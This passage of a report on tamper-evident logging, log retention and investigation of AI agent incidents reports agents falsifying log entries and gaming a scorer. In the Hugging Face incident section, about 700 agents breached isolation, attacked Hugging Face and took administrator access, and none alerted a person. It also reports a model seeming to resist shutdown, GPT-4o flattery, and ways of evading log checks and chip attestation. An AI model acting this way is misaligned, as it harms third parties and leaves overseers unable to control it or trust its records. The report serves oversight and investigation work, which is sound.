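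A similar proof shows that a longer log still contains an earlier one unchanged. It needs at most 21 hashes for a million entries, and few more for larger logs. *Right to History* (2026) cites work by Scott Crosby and Dan Wallach in which a log of 80 million events needed only 3 kilobytes of proof. The method is already widely used on the internet, in public logs of the certificates that websites use to prove their identity.

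A Merkle tree takes less computation to check than the chain, but it shares the chain's main weakness. transparency.dev's *Verifiable data structures* warns that an operator can change a record and recalculate the entire tree, and that an auditor without an earlier root cannot detect the change.

### Copies the company cannot change

Anchoring means placing the latest hash or root with someone the log's owner does not control. Sending a 32-byte root every minute adds up to only about 17 megabytes a year. The recipient learns nothing about the log's contents, so a company can anchor its log with a customer or even a competitor.

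A timestamping authority signs each hash with its arrival time. A transparency log publishes hashes from many organisations in one Merkle tree, and a public blockchain stores them on computers that no single organisation runs. A second server run by the company itself is not an adequate substitute. *A Black Box for Agentic Processes* (2026) points out that an append-only log under the same control can expose tampering, but readers still have to trust the operator.

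A longer interval between anchors gives the retailer more time to rewrite entries undetected. If it sends a root at the start of every minute, it can still change the user's 14:02:01 approval until 14:03:00. After that, any change to the log, including cutting off its end, gives a root that doesn't match the anchored one.

However, the outside party cannot restore a deleted log. If the company deletes the log and accepts the penalty for losing it, the root proves only that a log existed. An investigator can recover the contents only from a full copy that somebody else holds.

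Anchoring can also fail if a company keeps two logs. The retailer could give its insurer a version in which the manager ordered a test and give a customer's lawyer the real one. Each log would have valid hashes and a matching root, so the insurer and the lawyer could detect the deception only by comparing roots. Laurie and his co-authors concede that a log can defeat their auditing by showing different views to different clients, and that users must therefore treat each log as a trusted third party.

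Independent witnesses can make this comparison. In a common arrangement, a witness signs a new root only after checking that it extends the last one it saw, and readers reject any root without enough signatures. Sigsum, a transparency log design, has this signing built in. Witnesses check only that everybody sees the same log, and transparency.dev's *can i get a witness network* explains that they can't judge whether the contents are legitimate.

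### Testing an agent flight recorder

Bindschaedler, Botha and Siebenbrunner (2026), in *Agent Flight Recorder*, combined these methods in one prototype and measured what each added. The prototype works as follows:

1. It intercepts each tool call and writes an entry with the proposed action, the verdict of any safeguard, any human approval, the command that ran and its effects. The entry also identifies the information sources, the software versions and any other agent that delegated the task.
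2. It links the entries in a hash chain.
3. After every 100 entries it builds a Merkle tree with root M_t, and links that batch to the one before: R_t = H(M_t || R_{t−1}).
4. It prepares R_t for publication on a public blockchain. The contents of the entries stay private.

The entries leave out the model's reasoning text. Bindschaedler and his co-authors argue that its form varies between models, that it raises privacy and intellectual property concerns, and that some providers may forbid customers to log it. These are real obstacles, but in the retailer's case the recorder would not have captured the agent's assumption that a shared address meant a shared identity.

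The system is fast. In a test with 10,000 simulated events, the full version took a median of 47.6 microseconds per entry. Plain logging took 20.3 microseconds, so the system added about 27, although the paper's abstract describes the full 47.6 as added time. Each entry took up 512 bytes instead of 272. The entry that closed a batch took much longer, around 30 milliseconds, because the recorder also had to prepare a signed blockchain transaction. An agent that took 2,000 steps would still lose less than a second in total.

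Bindschaedler and his co-authors project that anchoring 100,000 events would cost $6,885 on the main Ethereum chain and $2.30 on a cheaper network built on top of it. At those rates, the 30,000 runs of 2,000 steps in the earlier storage example would cost about $4.1 million on the main chain and $1,400 on the cheaper network. The researchers recommend a public blockchain mainly for disputes between organisations that have not agreed on a neutral party beforehand, so a company that has already agreed with its auditor on a timestamping service may not need one.

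They then tampered with a log of 10,000 events at ten positions and checked whether the system detected the tampering. The percentages are the detection rates.

| Tampering | Plain log | Hash chain | Chain and Merkle batches | With anchoring |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Editing an entry | 0% | 90% | 100% | 100% |
| Deleting an entry | 0% | 90% | 100% | 100% |
| Changing the order | 0% | 100% | 100% | 100% |
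| Keeping two versions | 0% | 0% | 0% | 100% |

The chain missed edits and deletions only at the log's last entry, which has no later entry to expose the change. The Merkle batches caught those changes because the forger in the test didn't alter each batch's stored hashes. A forger with full control of the machine could recalculate those hashes too, and the paper acknowledges that detecting a cut-off ending after a break-in requires a copy stored elsewhere. The test produced no false alarms, as expected, since an unchanged log always gives the same hashes. The test mainly confirms that the code implements the mathematics correctly.

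The evidence that the recorder helps investigators is weaker. The researchers planted failures in simulated logs and wrote the searches themselves. When they looked for a particular safeguard decision, a text search of the plain log returned 79 matches, only one of them relevant, while a search by field in the new format returned only the right entry. Any log with well-labelled fields would probably do as well, with or without hashes. The researchers acknowledge that plain logging is a weak baseline and that they did not compare their system with a mature audit product or a cheaper form of anchoring. They used their only real data, 38 events from five runs of a coding agent, to check the speed measurements.

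Bindschaedler and his co-authors also describe the design's limits. If an action bypasses the recorder, there is no entry to protect. After an intruder takes over the machine, nobody can trust the new entries. An operator can also delay an anchor to gain time to rewrite entries, unless an outsider is watching for late anchors.

### The crew's logbook and the sealed recorder

An airline does not build its own flight recorders or control who opens them after an accident. Sokolov (2026), in *Hardware-rooted attestation for AI-agent evidence*, argues that an agent's signed log is more like a logbook that the crew write themselves. It may be honest, careful and tamper-evident, but readers still depend on the operator's own software. If the operator replaced the approved model or switched off a safety filter, that software could keep producing correctly signed entries that identified the approved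 model.

Sokolov proposes adding hardware attestation, in which a security chip signs a statement about the software a machine has loaded:

1. As the machine starts, the chip stores hashes of the programs that load. Engineers can arrange for it to include the model.
2. An outside verifier sends a random number, so that the company can't answer with an old statement.
3. The chip combines the random number with a hash of the agent's log entry, and signs the result together with the stored software hashes. The signing key is supposed never to leave the hardware.
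4. The verifier compares the software hashes with the values for the approved versions.

Sokolov tried this on one workstation, using a program that imitates such a chip. In the only four cases tested, the verifier accepted a correct statement, detected a changed model hash and an old statement sent again, and rejected a forged log entry attached to a genuine statement. A made-up value stood in for the model's hash. Sokolov presents the test as a demonstration that the steps work together, not as evidence that real hardware would resist an attack.

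Attestation could help with actions that bypass the recorder. If every tool call has to pass through one program, a verifier can check that the company ran the published version of that program rather than one with the logging removed. But readers then have to trust the chip's manufacturer and the verifier.

That trust has turned out to be misplaced for some chips. SecurityWeek describes TEE.fail, an attack in which researchers from Purdue University and Georgia Tech placed a device between a computer's processor and its memory to extract secret keys. They obtained keys from Intel and AMD systems, including some that an attacker could use to defeat Nvidia's attestation for AI chips. According to *Physical integrity, attestation, and the state of permissionless TEEs*, Intel and AMD both consider such physical attacks outside what their products are meant to resist. That may be reasonable when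 the feared attacker is a remote hacker, but a company suspected of tampering has physical access to the servers it owns.

Attackers do not always need physical access. *Insecure Despite Proven Updated* (2026) demonstrates a software-only attack that extracts the secret from which one generation of AMD server processors derives its attestation keys. A company that relies on attestation should therefore still anchor its logs, and an investigator should treat a valid statement from a chip as strong evidence but not proof.

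### Why the agent should not write its own record

Even a perfect chip can only identify which software wrote an entry, and the entry may still be false. Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt (2026), in *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration*, report that in roughly 7% of the transcripts they evaluated from the Hugging Face incident, OpenAI's agents had falsified entries in small tests, although by 13 July the agents had found no way to alter earlier entries. A hash chain would not have exposed the falsified entries, because they were already false when the recorder stored them.

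Dai, Yang and colleagues (2026) tested this weakness in *Hearsay*. They gave a coding agent's harness a hash chain over its own log, then made the harness leave out one of the model's replies in 14 runs and add a made-up sentence in 14 others. All 28 false records passed the chain's check because nobody had changed them after the harness wrote them.

Careful reading did not reliably catch altered records. When the researchers altered one detail in each of 115 records, the best AI reader noticed about half of the alterations, and panels of three people noticed 37%.

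A second log that the harness could not alter worked much better. It recorded the messages between the harness and the model, and separately the programs that ran and the files that changed. The researchers compared the two logs to find omissions, which appeared only in the outside log, and inventions or rewrites, which appeared only in the harness's log. This exposed all 28 false records. In a later test, with the comparison rules fixed in advance, it found 64 of 66 alterations and raised no false alarms on 84 unaltered records.

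The rules took some work to get right. With the exemptions that Dai and colleagues had named beforehand, 37 of 115 unaltered records in an earlier round would have triggered an alarm, mostly because of one harmless feature of the format. The tasks also lasted no more than seven minutes each, so the method has not yet been shown to work on agents that run for days.

The second log also revealed a fault that nobody had planted. SWE-agent, a widely used harness, rejects some of the model's replies, such as those containing several tool calls. It then prompts the model again without saving the rejected reply or recording the rejection. This happened in 19 of 28 runs in one set. The omission was unintentional, but an investigator reading the record would have seen no sign of a gap.

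Because of such gaps, Zhao (2026) separates integrity from completeness in *Auditable Claims about AI Agents*. A record has integrity if nobody has altered it, and is complete if it includes everything that happened. Zhao cites a draft from the Internet Engineering Task Force, an internet standards body, that would require tamper-evident records of agents' actions. A company could meet that requirement with a log that omits half of what its agent did.

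Zhao imagines a firm that claims a person approves every external email its agent sends. For one email, the agent's signed log contains a confirmation from the user and the mail server recorded the delivery, but the separate system that issues permissions has no record of one for that email. If that system's log is complete, this one email disproves the firm's claim under its written policy. To support the claim, the firm would have to match every email the mail server delivered with a permission.

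The recorder should therefore run where the agent cannot edit the log, and the log should not rely solely on the agent's account of its actions. In their later test, Dai and colleagues put the harness in an isolated network whose only outbound connection went through the external recorder, and gave the recorder's two parts separate database accounts. No attempt to connect by another route succeeded in any of the 84 runs. The retailer's database log can serve as a second source. If the harness logged 400 deletions and the database logged 500, the investigator would know to examine the discrepancy.

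An outside log of messages would not be enough on its own. In another of the *Hearsay* tests, a harness changed the result of a failed software test to a pass before the model saw it. The false result appeared in both the harness's log and the outside log of messages. The log of programs still had the test program's original exit code, which exposed the change in all 11 runs where there was a failure to hide.

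A company that controls both logs can still rewrite them together. Dai and colleagues found one check on this in the records of the model supplier, which had stored its own copy of all 708 exchanges in the later test. Every one matched the outside log exactly. The retailer could ask its model supplier for the same evidence. OpenAI supplies its own models, so no outside supplier has a copy of its internal tests, and it would have to arrange for someone else to hold one.

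## How long to keep the record and who may open it

If the model supplier deletes its copy of the log after 30 days and the retailer's customers start complaining in week six, the investigator has nothing to compare the retailer's copy with. Keeping records longer gives her a better chance of explaining a failure that nobody noticed at the time, but it also exposes people for longer, because agents' transcripts can contain customers' addresses, employees' mistakes, source code and, if the recorder is badly designed, working passwords.

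Text is cheap to store, so the main drawback of keeping records is the risk of exposure, which grows with the retention period. A company that logs 1,000 runs a day has about 30,000 on file under a 30-day rule and about 183,000 under a six-month rule, and one break-in could expose all of them.

### Legal minimums and contractual maximums

Article 19 of the EU AI Act (reproduced by activeMind.legal) requires providers of high-risk systems to keep their automatic logs for a period that suits the system's purpose, and at least six months. The European Commission's *Article 26* gives the same minimum for deployers, the organisations that use such systems. Both duties cover only logs under the company's control, and other laws, especially on data protection, can override them. The EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) forbids companies from keeping personal data in identifiable form for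 longer than their purpose requires, so a company can keep logs that identify people for two years only if its purpose requires it.

Neither minimum will apply before December 2027, because both are among the duties that have been postponed, as White & Case's *EU AI Omnibus enters into force, amending the AI Act* describes.

The model providers' standard terms mostly set a maximum time for keeping records, not a minimum. By default, OpenAI keeps logs for detecting abuse, which may include prompts and responses, for up to 30 days. It can keep them longer if the law requires it or if it needs them to protect its services or other people. Anthropic's *How long do you store my organization’s data?* says the company deletes what customers send and receive through its programming interface (API) within 30 days, with similar exceptions. According to Anthropic's *API and data retention*, as it stood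 in early December 2026, the company by default keeps no conversation content except for its most capable models. An investigator who asks for a conversation 20 days later may therefore find that no record of it exists.

Periods vary widely even within one company:

| Record | How long it lasts |
|---|---|
| OpenAI's abuse-monitoring logs | Up to 30 days |
| Anthropic API, most models | At most 30 days |
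| Anthropic API, most capable models | 30 days, as a condition of use |
| Content that Anthropic's safety systems flag | Up to 2 years |
| Sessions of agents that Anthropic hosts | Until the customer deletes them |
| Business customers' Claude Code sessions on users' machines | 6 years, unless the customer sets another period |
| Logs of high-risk systems in the EU | At least 6 months, once the duty applies |

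### What zero retention leaves behind

Under a zero data retention agreement, the provider does not store prompts or responses after answering a request. OpenAI and Anthropic offer this only to customers they approve, and both make exceptions. Anthropic still keeps the results of its automated safety checks, and may keep flagged conversations. OpenAI's *Offering Zero Data Retention for frontier models* (2026) says the company keeps images flagged as possible child sexual abuse material, which the law requires it to report. These exceptions preserve only what the automated checks detected, but an investigator of a slow failure usually needs the conversations they missed.

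Anthropic tried to end zero retention for its most capable models. From 9 June 2026 it required every customer of its Mythos and Fable models to let it store their conversations for 30 days. Anthropic's *Data retention practices for Covered Models* justifies this by noting that some attacks are visible only across many requests, such as when an attacker sends hundreds of slight variations of a forbidden prompt, hoping one will work. By default no employee could read the stored conversations, but a small group of approved reviewers could open them in particular circumstances, such as after an automated flag. Each access went into a log that the reviewers could not alter.

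Customers objected, as Anthropic had expected. Metz, in *Anthropic introduces zero data retention option for firms using advanced AI*, quotes its admission that the rule would "be unpopular" and posed real risks to the business, especially if competitors did not follow. In August OpenAI promised to go on offering zero retention for its frontier models. In September, Anthropic's *Developing Enterprise Frontier Safeguards with our customers* announced a compromise, which reached public testing on 23 November:

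1. The customer still has to keep prompts and responses for 30 days, but can store them in its own cloud account, encrypted with its own keys.
2. Anthropic's software, run by the cloud company, scans the stored data from time to time for signs of a sophisticated attack.
3. If the software finds something, the customer gets an alert with details and decides what to do. Anthropic also gets an alert but cannot open the data.

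OpenAI has previewed a similar system. Both companies designed these systems to catch misuse, and the systems are less suited to investigating accidents. Exame's *Empresas poderão usar o Claude sem deixar dados com a Anthropic* (2026) reports that Anthropic's system stores the records in a protected format that the customer's own staff cannot read directly. A retailer that wants to know why its agent deleted 400 accounts would still need the log from its own harness. The retailer can keep that log even if the supplier retains nothing, but there would then be no independent copy that could expose a false entry.

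### Extending the period when something looks wrong

Ezell and colleagues recommend a tiered scheme in which developers store complete activity logs for a default period, such as Anthropic's 30 days, and extend it if an incident needs further investigation. Developers could also keep logs longer from the start where failures are more likely or more serious, such as when an agent helps with financial decisions, can make purchases from a user's account or reads material about weapons. Ezell and colleagues accept that zero retention may rule out a full investigation, but suggest that strict eligibility rules could reduce some incidents, particularly misuse. That is reasonable for misuse, but vetting a customer, such as a bank, does not prevent its agent from making mistakes.

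The Hugging Face incident can test the scheme because 55 days passed between the first signal, around 26 May 2026, and containment on 20 July. A company in the same position might delete its logs on a fixed schedule and order a hold, which suspends deletion, only on 20 July.

| Retention | Oldest log left on 20 July | Logs from 26 May | Logs from the alert of 27 June |
|---|---|---|---|
| 30 days | 20 June | Deleted on 25 June | Saved, with 7 days to spare |
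| 90 days | 21 April | Saved, with 35 days to spare | Saved, with 67 days to spare |
| Six months | 20 January | Saved, with 129 days to spare | Saved, with 160 days to spare |

Under the 30-day rule, the evidence from May disappears two days before the June alert, so the June responders could not have examined what the first team saw, even if someone had told them about it.

The investigator also needs the events that led up to the first signal. An agent left the first note on 12 May, 14 days before the team noticed anything. The minimum retention period is therefore

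delay before the hold + time from first relevant event to first signal = 55 + 14 = 69 days.

Ninety days would have been enough here. But if the team had ordered a hold on 26 May, the delay would have been zero, and even a 30-day log would still have contained the note. (OpenAI's report reconstructs events in May, so the company evidently kept some of its internal records for long enough.)

An early hold can thus be as useful as a longer default retention period, and it exposes far fewer people. Software could order a hold automatically whenever a monitor pages staff. In the invented example of a million runs and 1,090 pages to staff a year, the company would hold about one run in a thousand. The hold must also cover shared services such as Artifactory, where the agents left their notes.

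No one will place a hold on records of a failure that nobody has noticed, such as a bias in a diagnostic system. Systems that can fail this way need a long default retention period, which is a good reason to base the period on the harm a system could do rather than on how often it has failed.

### The two-hour tape and the 30-day video

On 5 January 2024, a panel covering an unused doorway blew out of an Alaska Airlines Boeing 737 minutes after take-off from Portland, Oregon. Flight 1282 landed safely. Its cockpit voice recorder kept only the most recent two hours, and nobody cut its power in time, so it recorded over the crew's conversation during the emergency. The US National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB) lost that evidence even though everyone knew about the accident at once. In May 2024 Congress passed a law that required 25-hour voice recorders and gave airlines six years to fit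 them to existing aircraft.

A 25-hour recorder gives people a day to switch it off before it records over an accident, but it could not have recorded the cause of this one. Workers at Boeing's factory had removed the panel in September 2023, and somebody put it back without the bolts that should have held it. Boeing could not find any paperwork for the job. The NTSB asked for security video of the factory, but Boeing kept the footage for only 30 days and had recorded over it months before the accident.

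An AI developer can keep some records longer than others. A note that an engineer widened an agent's permissions and a manager approved the change takes up a few hundred bytes and reveals little about any customer. The company could keep records of approvals and version changes while it uses the system and for several years afterwards. It could delete the transcripts, which contain most of the private material, after a few months.

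### When a court overrides the deletion schedule

A court can require a company to keep user data that it has promised to delete. The New York Times sued OpenAI in December 2023, alleging that the company had used its articles without permission. In May 2025 Magistrate Judge Ona Wang ordered OpenAI to preserve output logs that it would otherwise delete, including ChatGPT conversations that users had deleted, which OpenAI normally erases within 30 days. Business customers with zero-retention agreements were exempt. OpenAI objected that the order violated its users' privacy, but District Judge Sidney Stein upheld it in June.

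OpenAI's duty to save new conversations ended on 26 September 2025, but it had to keep those it had already saved. The court later ordered the company to give the newspaper's side a sample of 20 million conversations with identifying details removed, and Judge Stein upheld that order in January 2026.

Both sides had a reasonable case. Someone who asked ChatGPT about an illness and then deleted the conversation had relied on OpenAI's promise. But the newspaper could hardly prove what ChatGPT had produced if OpenAI kept erasing the output. The order covered so many people because nobody could say in advance which conversations mattered. With a log indexed by run, version and tool, a company could offer a narrower hold, such as preserving only the runs that used a particular database.

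The case also gives companies more reason to record less, because a court could order them to hand over safety logs in an unrelated lawsuit. Voluntary logging will remain risky for companies until lawmakers limit the use of safety records in court or require companies to keep them.

### Deleting a record by destroying its key

Even a company that is free to delete a record may struggle to find every copy, because some are in backups or on locked storage that refuses deletions. Encryption offers a way around this:

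1. The recorder creates a random key for each run and encrypts the contents with it.
2. It stores the encrypted contents in as many places as the company likes, and the key in a separate system.
3. When the retention period ends, the company destroys the key and every backup of it. All copies of the contents become unreadable at once.

This is compatible with a hash chain if the chain contains only hashes of the contents. The prototype that Bindschaedler and colleagues built can store the hashes and contents separately. It also gives each event its own key, so an operator can show an auditor three events out of a thousand without revealing the rest. But the recorder calculates these keys from one key per batch, and the batch keys from a single master secret. Bindschaedler and his co-authors acknowledge that anyone who forces the operator to hand over a batch key can read the whole batch.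 Destroying one event's key is also useless, because anyone with the master secret can calculate it again. A company that wants to delete individual records by destroying their keys needs an independent random key for each record.

The hash that stays in the chain can also reveal the deleted content. If that content was only a ten-digit phone number, there are 10 billion possibilities. A computer that tries 10 million numbers a second would find the one with the matching hash in at most 17 minutes. The recorder can prevent this by adding a long random number to the content before hashing it, and destroying that number together with the key.

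It is unsettled whether destroying an encryption key legally counts as deleting the data. The GDPR gives people a right to have their data erased but doesn't define erasure. In 2018 France's data protection authority, the CNIL, wrote that destroying a key comes close to the effects of erasure, but left open whether it is equivalent. The US standards agency NIST accepts the method for clearing storage devices under certain conditions, but its guidance doesn't interpret privacy law.

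The argument for accepting key destruction as deletion is that data nobody can read can't harm anyone. But the encrypted data still exist, an employee may have copied the key, and someone may one day break the encryption. The EU's Court of Justice ruled in September 2025 that coded data are not necessarily personal data for someone who cannot identify the people concerned. That reasoning may help companies that destroy their keys, but the case was about comments that a public body had passed to a consultancy under code numbers. Amendments to the GDPR were still under negotiation in July 2026, according to White & Case. The cautious course is to destroy the key at once and delete the encrypted copies as backups expire. If a court has ordered the company to preserve the record, the company has to preserve the key too.

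### When the maker holds the evidence

In April 2019 a Tesla on Autopilot, the company's driver-assistance system, ran through a junction in Key Largo, Florida, and hit a parked vehicle. The crash killed Naibel Benavides Leon and badly injured her boyfriend, Dillon Angulo. Within minutes the car sent a record of the crash to Tesla's servers and deleted its own copy. For years Tesla told the victims' side that it could not find the data. Their experts then recovered traces from the damaged car's computer, which showed that Tesla had received the record. Tesla conceded mistakes but denied hiding evidence.

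In August 2025 the jury in *Benavides v. Tesla* found the company one-third responsible and ordered it to pay about $243 million. The verdict concerned Autopilot and Tesla's warnings about it, so it does not settle whether the company withheld the record deliberately. The motive hardly matters to the question of who should hold the record, because the family would have had the same difficulty getting the evidence either way. They succeeded because the wrecked car contained a second trace of it. When an agent runs in a developer's data centre, outside experts have no equivalent of the car to search.

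### Keeping the contents private after an investigation

Investigators who take custody of a recording also need rules about who else may hear it. US law forbids the NTSB to publish cockpit audio, although the agency releases written transcripts. Spokane Public Radio's *The NTSB tries to keep cockpit audio recordings private* traces the ban to a Delta Air Lines crash in 1988. Shortly before take-off, the crew had joked about flight attendants' dating habits so that the joke would be on the recording "in case we crash". The tape's release embarrassed the pilots and the airline, and Congress passed the ban.

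In 2026 the NTSB broke this confidence by accident. It was investigating the crash of UPS flight 2976 in Louisville, Kentucky, which killed 15 people, and wanted to identify a ringing sound on the recording. It published spectrograms, which are images of a sound's frequencies over time. Scott Manley, an engineer and pilot who makes videos, said online that someone could probably turn the images back into audio. John McElhone, who runs a small turbine company and says he knows nothing about audio, did so in about ten minutes with AI tools. He did not post the result, but other people posted theirs. The NTSB took down the public files of all its investigations, then restored all but 41, which were still under review.

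Manley thought the audio made the pilots seem calmer and more professional than the transcript did, so secrecy can also hurt the people it is meant to protect. But staff need to know beforehand which of their recorded words may become public. Before publishing a chart or a redacted excerpt of an agent's log, a custodian should ask someone to try to reconstruct the original from it.

### Four possible custodians

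| Custodian | Advantages | Drawbacks |
|---|---|---|
| Developer | Understands the format and can find patterns across customers | May be the party under investigation |
| Customer | Keeps its secrets on its own systems | May itself be at fault, and sees only its own part of a wider incident |
| Escrow agent | Has less stake in the outcome and releases records on agreed terms | Depends on whoever pays it, and is a tempting target for thieves |
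| Regulator | Has legal powers and a public duty | Would hold private data on a vast number of people who did nothing wrong |

It is most practical for the developer to keep the records for everyday monitoring, but after a serious accident the developer is the least credible party to hold them. Letting customers keep the records suits banks and hospitals. But if one faulty model version caused failures at 200 companies, an investigator would have to ask all 200 for their records, and some would refuse. A regulator doesn't need to hold all the records in advance. The NTSB leaves recorders with the airlines and takes them after an accident, which works because an airline can't easily edit the recording. An AI regulator would need similar assurance against editing before leaving the logs with companies.

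An escrow agent, a third party that holds something until agreed conditions are met, could provide it by storing an encrypted copy it cannot read. The developer, the customer and the regulator can then each hold a share of the key, so that any two of them can open the record. Suppose the key is the number 7. Someone picks a random slope, say 3, and draws the line y = 7 + 3x. The developer gets the line's height at x = 1, which is 10, the customer gets the height at x = 2, which is 13, and the regulator gets the height at x = 3, which is 16. Any two of them can draw the line through their points and read off the 7 at x = 0. A single point fits lines with every possible height at x = 0, so one party alone learns nothing about the key. Real systems use very large numbers and arithmetic that wraps around like a clock. The developer cannot block an investigation that the customer and the regulator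 both want, and the regulator cannot browse the records alone.

A developer's internal tests have no customer, so this arrangement needs a different third member for them. OpenAI's evaluations in July 2026 were internal, and the outside investigators depended on OpenAI for access. An elected staff representative or an independent safety organisation could hold the third share. The escrow agent would also need to receive its copy while the tests were running, because a copy made after an accident can contain only what the developer still has and chooses to send.

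## Investigating an incident from the records

An investigator with the records still has to determine what happened and why. Working in a fixed order helps, because an early mistake, such as losing a log, weakens everything that follows. Suppose she arrives at the retailer the day after its agent deleted the 400 genuine accounts.

1. She preserves the evidence before anyone repairs anything. She copies the logs, the agent's settings and the database, hashes each copy, and keeps a list of everyone who handles them.
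2. She fixes the scope by writing down the questions, dates and systems she will examine. The dates have to begin before the first sign of trouble, so here they begin no later than Monday, when the engineer widened the agent's permissions. The retailer's managers should not be able to veto an extension if the evidence leads further back.
3. She builds a timeline from all the logs. She marks which events come from a record and which she has inferred, and she leaves gaps visible instead of filling them with the likeliest story.
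4. She tests explanations. She lists several that fit the timeline and looks for evidence that would rule each one out.
5. She separates the immediate cause, the last thing that went wrong before the harm, from the conditions that allowed it.
6. She recommends changes, each with an owner, a deadline and a way to check that it worked.

Preserving evidence can conflict with stopping the damage. When OpenAI replaced Artifactory on 6 July 2026, the new version started with an empty cache, which erased the agents' messages from the running service. OpenAI had saved the old server's storage, but the outside investigators from METR and Redwood Research, Wijk and colleagues, saw no message board activity from before the switch. For the board that agents set up afterwards, the investigators used a copy that OpenAI made on 20 July. By then agents had gained administrator access to the cluster that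 ran Artifactory, so they could have altered the messages. The investigators think this unlikely but cannot rule it out.

### Sorting the causes of the deletion

Ezell and colleagues offer a framework for finding and testing explanations. It sorts the causes of an agent's failure into three groups:

- System factors are choices in the agent's design and development that stay the same wherever people use it. They include the training data and human feedback, the learning method, the system prompt and the harness.
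- Contextual factors belong to the particular job. They include the way the user defined the task, the tools the agent had, and the information it received.
- Cognitive errors are visible flaws in what the agent did with its inputs. It may fail to notice something (observation), misjudge what it means (understanding), choose badly between options (decision-making) or carry out its choice wrongly (action execution).

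Cognitive errors are the most immediate causes of the harm, but they arise from the system and its context. Ezell and his co-authors use the term to suggest hypotheses that an investigator can check. The term does not imply that an agent has a mind like a person's.

Here is the framework applied to the retailer's ten-entry log.

| Group | Possible cause | Where the evidence is |
|---|---|---|
| System | The harness passed on only 50 of the 790 accounts, and its approval screen showed no names | Entries 4 and 6 |
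| Contextual | The request did not define a duplicate, and the agent had a right to delete that nobody had tested | Entries 2 and 3 |
| Observation | The agent never looked at the other 740 accounts | Entry 4 |
| Understanding | It treated people at the same address as one customer | Entry 5 |
| Decision-making | It proposed to delete the accounts instead of marking them as suspected duplicates | Entries 5 and 6 |
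| Action execution | No fault found, because the command did what the agent intended | Entry 9 |

To choose between these candidates, the investigator reruns the agent from entry 4, changing one thing at a time. Suppose 92 of 100 unchanged reruns delete the accounts. When she gives the model all 790 accounts, 90 of 100 still do. When she rewrites the request to say that duplicates must share a name and a date of birth, only 4 do. The vague request therefore mattered a great deal, but the missing rows probably mattered little, since the difference between 92 and 90 is well within chance.

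Researchers have run tests like this on models that seemed to disobey on purpose. *If we had a misalignment warning shot* describes an experiment in which Gemini 3 Pro was explicitly told to use only one tool, but broke this instruction when the tool was corrupted. This looked like deliberate deception, but it stopped once the instructions covered what to do if the tool failed. In another experiment, a model that seemed to resist being shut down had received no clear instruction on whether to finish its maths problems first. Such a test identifies a change that prevents the behaviour, but it doesn't prove that the original run was an innocent misunderstanding, since a model willing to bend a vague rule might still obey a clear one.

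The agent's mistake about addresses is the immediate cause of the retailer's loss. The conditions behind it include the vague request, the untested permission and the uninformative approval screen. If any one of these had been absent, the retailer might have kept the accounts. Sometimes no single condition is at fault. Ezell and colleagues describe how an April 2025 update made OpenAI's GPT-4o excessively flattering. OpenAI concluded that several changes that had each looked beneficial may have caused the problem together. An investigator looking for one root cause could have examined each change separately and found no fault.

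The framework has no separate group for management. It classes the agent's excessive access as a contextual factor, but the investigator also needs to know why a manager approved that access without a test. The Human Factors Analysis and Classification System, which is used in aviation and which Ezell and his co-authors cite as a model, covers management more clearly. Its four levels are unsafe acts, the preconditions for them, unsafe supervision, and organisational influences. The approval belongs under supervision. If the retailer had no rule requiring tests, that is an organisational influence.

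The recommendations should address the conditions as well as the mistake. A clearer request would help, but if 4 runs in 100 still go wrong and the retailer runs this job 1,000 times a year, it can expect about 40 bad deletions a year. Names on the approval screen, a waiting period before a deletion becomes permanent, and a required test before anyone widens an agent's permissions would all limit the harm from mistakes the investigator has not foreseen.

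### Six days inside OpenAI

The investigators of the Hugging Face breach had far more to reconstruct. Hjalmar Wijk and Ajeya Cotra of METR, a nonprofit that tests advanced AI models, and Ryan Greenblatt of Redwood Research spent six days at OpenAI over three visits between 29 July and 16 August 2026. They had agreed on seven questions with the company: which models took part, what instructions the agents had, what they did and in what order, how they reasoned, whether they concealed their actions, whether they collaborated, and, at OpenAI's request, whether the ExploitGym test itself contributed.

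The investigators began with about 80 transcripts and 150,000 reconstructed message board entries. OpenAI then added some 200 transcripts and all 1.2 million entries, most of which were fragments of files, but the full set arrived late on the last day of the first visit. OpenAI had found these early transcripts by searching for signs of steps in the intrusion. That search favours agents that took part in the attack, so the transcripts are a poor basis for judging how many agents stayed out. For the third visit, OpenAI ran a simple search for any mention of the main message board and supplied 1,196 transcripts, some of which the investigators already had, bringing the total to about 1,300. The investigators also spoke in some depth with nine OpenAI researchers.

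Wijk and colleagues found that about 1,200 agents, which OpenAI had meant to isolate from one another, exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files. About 700 of them joined an attack on Hugging Face, mostly in the hope of learning how the program that scored them worked. Many had been given tasks that were impossible as set, and they were looking for a way to trick that program. Some agents coordinated the others, and one of these coordinators sent roughly a tenth of all the assignments on the board while it was active. Other agents risked failing their own tasks to gather information for the group. Agents often wrote that the attack was outside their task, but this rarely stopped them. Between three and six agents considered alerting a person, but the investigators found none that did so.

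The agents worked out how to produce the correct answers within hours, but they wrongly believed that the scorer would read their transcripts and disqualify answers they had not earned. Much of what followed, including the attack, was an attempt to get around this supposed check. OpenAI used no such check, so the agents could have submitted the answers and received full marks.

Of the factors in Ezell's framework, the inquiry covers context and cognitive errors in detail. The agents had impossible tasks, a shared service they could use to communicate, and in some cases enough budget to run for days. The inquiry covers system factors much less. An OpenAI researcher told the investigators that the company had trained agents to collaborate with other agents in certain cases, which could explain why these agents took orders from strangers on a message board. The investigators could not pursue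 this because the origins of the behaviour in training were out of scope.

### Estimating what was missing

The transcripts gave only approximate start and end times, and OpenAI said it lacked the time and computing power to recover when each action happened. Without that information, an investigator cannot tell which agent had an idea first and which copied it.

The investigators estimated when steps took place from moments when an agent happened to learn the time, for example by running a command that prints the date. If step 100 of a run took place at 14:00 and step 200 at 14:10, they placed step 150 at 14:05. To check the method, they hid known times one by one and estimated each from its neighbours. Over about 139,000 cases, the median error was around 12 seconds and 99.8% of the estimates were within five minutes, though the worst was wrong by about nine hours. The known times cluster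 together, so this check mostly covered stretches that were easy to date.

The investigators also needed to know how much of the agents' activity the transcripts covered. They took a random sample of 100 messages from the board and had an AI agent search the transcripts for the moment when each was written.

| Result of the search | Messages |
|---|---|
| Found the agent and the action that wrote the message | 93 |
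| Found the agent, or the agent whose script probably sent the message, but not the action | 6 |
| Found neither | 1 |

The investigators concluded that agents in their set produced well over 95% of the activity on the board, and that the transcripts contained a bit over 90% of that activity. Some transcripts end too early, and others have gaps where an agent's software environment restarted and wiped the recent part of the record. A separate estimate of the loss from these restarts was 3% to 4%, which is consistent with those figures.

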